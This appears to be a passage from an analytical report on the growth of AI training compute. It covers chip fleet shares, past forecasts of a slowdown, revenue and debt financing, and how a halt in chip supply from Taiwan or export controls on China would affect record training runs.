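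Final training runs use only a minority of research compute. If OpenAI gave half its fleet to research and a quarter of that half to one final run, the run would get one eighth of the fleet. One eighth of the December 2025 fleet could perform about 7e26 FLOP in 90 days, which is between Grok 4's total and Astra's. The quarter is only an illustration, but Astra's hardware implies a similar share. Its roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, or 14% of the December 2025 fleet. The fleet had grown by the time OpenAI trained Astra, so the actual share was smaller.

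If a developer increased the share of its chips used for its largest training run from an eighth to a half, training compute would rise fourfold without any new chips. That equals about ten months of growth at 5× a year, but the developer could do it only once and would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

A developer's largest training run can shrink even while its computing capacity grows. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its total research spending was rising. This choice makes sense if using chips for experiments improves the next model more than using them for a longer final run.

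Serving customers takes chips that could be used for training, but more efficient hardware partly offsets this. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A developer can therefore serve many more users without diverting a proportional number of chips from training.

Finally, a developer may delay a run for reasons unrelated to chips. OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August 2026 while it strengthened its controls after a security incident, and restarted it at the end of the month. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises about 14% a month, so a short delay has little effect on the longer trend.

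The size of individual sites does not explain the shortfall. The largest known data center, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It could complete a run of 2.2e27 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice Astra's total. Lee projected that by the end of 2027, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Over three months, that is about 1.4e28 FLOP, within a factor of two of the efficiency limit.

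### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several researchers have predicted that training compute would soon have to grow more slowly. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every three and a half months. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments, and that the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

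Carey then estimated that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the trend would reach this limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. He set the American government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of national output, which the trend would reach in roughly 5 to 6 years. Much cheaper specialized hardware could add another three or four years, so he concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

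Carey was right that the trend could not last, but cost did not end it. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used no more than about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, five years later, cost $490 million to train. Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds on how long the trend could last. He was more cautious than OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a committee of Congress in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. By 2023, that would have required a training run with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

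Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar calculation and added two other limits. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training one model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already.

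They projected that training would reach the limit of chip supply at the end of 2025, when a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They assumed that data centers received 35 million chips a year, each running at 1.63e14 FLOP/s, so three years of deliveries would provide 1.7e22 FLOP/s. The 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 provided about 6.4e21 FLOP/s at 40% utilization, so they assumed more than twice as much capacity for 2022 as existed three years later. They knew that their figure was probably too high, but a tenfold error would have changed the date by only a year.

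The growth rate mattered far more. On the trend line that Lohn and Musser used, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed about 9e25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra used a little over half of that two years later. As Lohn and Musser suspected, the 3.4-month doubling had already ended when they wrote. Their warning did not apply to the slower growth of 4× to 5× a year that continued afterward.

CSET, the Georgetown University center that published the paper, also considered coordination between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could divide the work much further. Its example, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 chips, and developers have since trained models on more than 100,000. CSET expected that developers would have to rely less on adding compute and more on other approaches to keep making progress. Developers did improve their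 methods, but they also kept increasing compute.

Nesov forecasts that training compute will grow 3.55× a year until about 2028, when the largest training systems would cost $140 billion and could perform runs of 5e28 FLOP. If budgets then stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4× a year. He does not particularly expect this scenario, which assumes that AI brings no transformative advance before then.

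In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth will also slow because larger expansions take longer to complete. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data center or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in investment therefore adds about a year before investors learn whether the last expansion paid off, and they are unlikely to commit to the next one until they know. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of chips and data centers around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

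Epoch AI thought that the largest runs could still grow 5× a year for another one or two years, because developers could devote a larger share of their computing to training. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, whereas the forecast had started from growth of 2.2× a year. Yet training compute has so far fallen below the fivefold trend, if the estimate for Astra is right. One year is too short to refute a forecast about the next decade, and much of the new capacity comes from projects planned before the forecast.

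| Forecast | Main limit | Expected timing | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Cost of one project | Within 3.5–10 years | The 3.5-month doubling ended by 2020, far below the cost limits |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Cost, chip supply and coordination | Within 2–3 years | The 3.4-month doubling had already ended, but growth of 4–5× a year continued |
| Nesov, 2025 | Size of budgets | After about 2028 | Too early to judge |
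| Epoch AI, 2025 | Time needed to build | Over the next few years | Laboratories' spending has sped up, while the largest known runs have grown more slowly |

The two older forecasts were poor guides to the following years because they showed only that an extreme growth rate was impossible, which did not rule out slower but still rapid growth. The laboratories' share of capacity is a firmer basis for a forecast because it cannot exceed 100% and several developers are already competing for it.

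### Revenue and borrowing

The strongest reason to expect continued growth is that customers have begun to pay for it. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If revenue went back to tripling each year, it would pass $1 trillion, roughly the whole industry's capital spending in 2026, around August 2028.

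Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while the large cloud companies' capital spending is growing 1.7× a year. This is consistent with the two laboratories still gaining a larger share of the world's chips, although some of the extra money went to higher rents rather than more computing.

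A developer can also expand before it has the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment.

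Most lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. The main group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while those who lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, and who are repaid after the others, required 8.5%.

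Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the laboratories' growth. The evidence supports this for 2026 and 2027, but the guarantees concentrate the risk in Broadcom and Google, which would lose sales and have to compensate lenders at the same time if demand for AI fell. Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At about $45 billion a gigawatt for chips and buildings, as in the Anthropic deals, that would cost around $900 billion.

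Borrowing can move chips from one buyer to another and lead suppliers to build factories, but it cannot make those factories quicker to build. Serving paying customers also takes chips. It cost Anthropic $2.7 billion to serve users in 2025, about 60% of its projected revenue of $4.5 billion. If that ratio held, most of each additional dollar from customers would pay for the computing they used, and investors would still have to provide much of the money for larger training runs.

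## What an interruption of chip supply from Taiwan would do to training

Forecasts of training compute, including Cannell's, usually assume that Taiwan will keep producing AI chips. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could interrupt production for weeks or even years. The effect on training would depend on which production steps stopped, how soon factories elsewhere could take over, and how much training developers could do with the chips they already had.

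### Which steps are in Taiwan

TSMC did 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), and Taiwan's share is close to TSMC's. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC still makes nearly all of its 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan. It also quotes US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying in December 2026 that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in America were made domestically. Lutnick was contrasting the past with a new factory, so the current figure may be higher.

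| Step | Main location |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States |

Korean memory factories could keep running if chip supply from Taiwan stopped, but there would be few processors to use their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix also relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks, so Korean memory production itself depends partly on Taiwan.

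Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on a chip. It could supply replacement factories in other countries, but only as fast as it can build the machines. It was already planning to expand output for 2028, according to an analyst's question in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Server assembly would be easier to move, since the large Taiwanese assemblers already have plants in North America.

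### Chips made in Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began high-volume production at the end of 2024, according to company remarks from January 2026 reproduced by SemiWiki. Mint reports that Apple expected to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and that AMD had shipped millions of server processors made there. Nvidia's production there started later. In *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, Saleem (2026) reported in July that the factory had produced some of its first Blackwell chips for the GB300 system, but that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

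In December, TSMC still did all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so dies made in Arizona were normally sent there to be packaged. According to I-Connect007, the main Blackwell chips need CoWoS, an advanced packaging method, to join their dies to eight stacks of memory. If Taiwan stopped packaging, Arizona could keep making dies, but nobody could turn them into finished chips. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 does not need CoWoS, but it also lacks the fast chip-to-chip connections that large training runs use.

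TSMC's Arizona campus would make the shortage of dies less severe than it first appears. TSMC describes the campus as a site for tens of thousands of wafers a month. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, or 33,000 a month, so a completed campus could cover much of that demand if it made fewer chips for phones and other products. But Arizona currently makes 4-nanometer chips, so it can supply Blackwell but not Rubin, Nvidia's 3-nanometer generation.

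The dates in the timetable below come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026), and Mint's report of the December ceremony.

| Arizona site | Status or expected date |
|---|---|
| First TSMC chip factory | In volume production |
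| Second TSMC chip factory | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third TSMC chip factory | Equipment arrives from September 2027 |
| Fourth TSMC chip factory | Construction began in March 2026 |
| Fifth TSMC chip factory | Construction began in December 2026 |
| Amkor packaging plant | Production by early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS before 2029 |

Amkor, an American packaging company, could therefore close the gap about a year before TSMC does. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that the two companies reached a long-term agreement in June. Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) says TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor under the agreement. Intel's packaging might be available sooner, but neither Intel nor Amkor could quickly replace all of Taiwan's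 output. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei said packaging supply was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the total planned investment at $265 billion for 12 facilities. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists these as ten chip factories and two packaging plants. But Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, saying it would depend on the market and customer demand.

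TSMC is also building 13 chip and packaging factories in Taiwan. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports plans for three more packaging plants at a site in southern Taiwan where two are already in mass production. Qin and Yang (2026) write in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the site is in Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people that is becoming one of the world's largest centers for advanced packaging. Taiwan's share of production could fall over the next few years while the number of chips that depend on Taiwan keeps rising.

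### A stop in output

If the world's installed base of AI chips triples every year, two-thirds of the chips running at any time are less than a year old. If deliveries stop completely, capacity stays where it is instead of tripling, so it is a third of the expected level after one year and a ninth after two.

A partial stop does less damage. If a fraction q of the expected new chips never arrives, capacity after t years, as a share of the level it would otherwise have reached, is

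[1 + (1 − q) × (3^t − 1)] / 3^t

The first term is the capacity at the start, and the second is the part of the expected growth that still happens. The table also includes a case in which factories keep running but cannot expand, so each year adds only as many chips as were added in the year before the interruption. The last column converts the shortfall after two years into months of growth at the normal rate.

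| New supply | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Growth lost after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 33% | 11% | 24 months |
| 10% of the expected chips | 62% | 40% | 20% | 18 months |
| 50% of the expected chips | 79% | 67% | 56% | 6 months |
| Same number as the year before | 77% | 56% | 26% | 15 months |

Losing half of a rapidly growing supply for two years would set training back less than keeping production flat, because expected output triples each year along with the installed base. By the second year, half of the expected output would be more than the factories' entire output in the year before the interruption. The 50% row therefore assumes that factories outside Taiwan keep expanding at the old pace, which would be hard if they lost suppliers in Taiwan.

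For leading AI chips, the top two rows of the table come closest to showing the effect of a complete stop in Taiwan before 2028. The loss of supply could exceed TSMC's 90% share of advanced manufacturing, because almost every large AI chip also needs packaging. Developers outside China would at first receive few chips beyond those already finished.

How long the loss lasted would depend on what happened to the factories. After a blockade, they might restart within months if equipment and staff were unharmed. Replacing destroyed factories would take years. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, under normal conditions and using an established process. Wei says a new technology takes more than five years to go from development to high-volume production. Other manufacturers couldn't take over quickly either, because customers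 would have to redesign their chips for a different process.

This calculation probably overstates the loss from long stops, because the installed base might not have kept tripling for years even without a stop. At the most recent growth estimate of 2.6× a year, capacity after a one-year stop would be 38% of the expected level.

### How long records could continue

The largest training runs could keep growing after chip deliveries stopped. If installation took one quarter, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet in use at the end of 2025. Installing them would have raised capacity from 16 million to 20 million even if production had stopped that day. After a year, capacity would have been 42% of the expected 48 million, instead of 33% without them. Some of these chips might have been at server factories in Taiwan, so the increase could have been smaller.

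A developer could also make its largest training run longer and use more of its chips for it. The table starts from a 90-day run on an eighth of a developer's fleet, the illustrative share used earlier for OpenAI, and extends the run to 8.6 months, the estimated maximum useful length. The last column shows how long the cumulative gain could sustain fivefold annual growth.

| Change | Gain | Cumulative gain | Time covered |
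|---|---|---|---|
| Install the chips already sold | 1.25× | 1.25× | 2 months |
| Train for 8.6 months instead of 90 days | 2.9× | 3.6× | 10 months |
| Use half of the fleet instead of an eighth | 4× | 15× | 20 months |
| Double the developer's share of the world's chips | 2× | 29× | 25 months |

Record training runs could in principle keep growing at their previous rate for about two years without new chips, so published training figures would show little sign of the interruption during that time.

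The last two changes would take chips away from other uses. A developer that put half of its fleet into one run would have fewer chips for experiments and customers. The five leading developers had about 38% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, so they could all double their shares only by taking most of the chips that everyone else used. Chip rental prices would rise sharply, which would favor companies with long contracts.

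A developer that had already trained on half of its fleet for most of a year could make its next run only slightly larger until production recovered.

### What export controls show

Chinese developers have already had to train models with a restricted supply of chips. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had slower connections between chips. A year later, the United States restricted the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed.

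Several Chinese developers publish enough detail for a rough estimate of training compute. A language model needs about 6 FLOP for each token and each parameter that is active while it processes that token. Applied to the developers' own figures, this rule gives:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 |
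| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8e24 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 |

All three models used less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, although they came out about two years after it. Grok 4 came out in the same month as Kimi K2 and used more than 150 times as much compute. This small group shows no sign of fivefold annual growth, and that absence is what one would expect if scarce chips were holding training back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

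But this explanation doesn't fully fit DeepSeek's own figures. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. Running the same chips for 8.6 months would have given it more than four times as much compute. Though short of chips, DeepSeek evidently did not make its largest run as large as possible. It designed a model that needed little compute to train, and probably had better uses for the remaining time, such as experiments. Developers facing an interruption in Taiwan might make the same choice, so two years of continued records is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

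The restrictions on China were also far from complete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even the low figure is about five times the number DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

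Neither method would help much in a global shortage, because both redirect chips that TSMC has already made. Domestic production depends less on TSMC. Huawei's Ascend chips gave Chinese developers an alternative to Nvidia, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make the Ascend processor dies on the mainland. However, Huawei also obtained many dies from TSMC through an intermediary, and American controls on HBM limited how many finished chips it could make. If Taiwan stopped production, China would probably lose a smaller share of its new supply than the United States would, but it would start from a much smaller installed base.

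Export controls are better evidence of how developers adapt to a chip shortage than of how much they would lose in an interruption of supply from Taiwan. Chinese developers kept releasing competitive models by improving their methods, but some of those improvements drew on research that American companies had done with far more compute. If supply from Taiwan stopped, every developer would face the shortage at the same time.

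### An exception or part of the forecast

Cannell treated a disaster in Taiwan as a reason his forecast might fail, but didn't give it a probability. Epoch AI's scenario for the laboratories' growing share of world computing capacity similarly assumes that this capacity triples every year. That is reasonable for projecting what happens if current trends continue, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to continue.

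In their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail progress before 2043, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as their main example. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1.8% a year, or roughly 10% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2032. The 30% is their judgment, and it covers wars elsewhere as well.

Even that risk would change Cannell's forecast only moderately. If he had left out a 10% risk of a war that would rule out human-level AI by 2032, including it would lower his 75% chance of reaching it by then to about 67%. The actual effect would be smaller, because developers might reach human-level AI before the war or with the chips they already had. Estimates of the most likely date can therefore leave out Taiwan without much error, but estimates of how late AI might arrive need to include it.

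Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. In a recession of that size, developers might not be able to afford the larger training runs their existing chips would allow. Governments might also claim part of the remaining computing capacity for military use.

The American government evidently takes the risk seriously. The Korea Times reports that President Trump has pressed Taiwan to reduce the concentration of chipmaking on the island, and Lutnick said that the new factories would protect the United States. TSMC attributes the same $265 billion investment to strong demand from American customers, so the amount doesn't show how seriously the company takes the risk of war.

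Lutnick said that domestic factories would eventually meet 40% and then 50% of American demand for the most advanced chips. If factories outside Taiwan could finish 40% of the world's AI chips and keep increasing their output, a two-year interruption of supply from Taiwan would set computing capacity back by about eight months instead of 24. Reaching that share would require packaging plants as well as chip factories, and is unlikely before the end of the decade.
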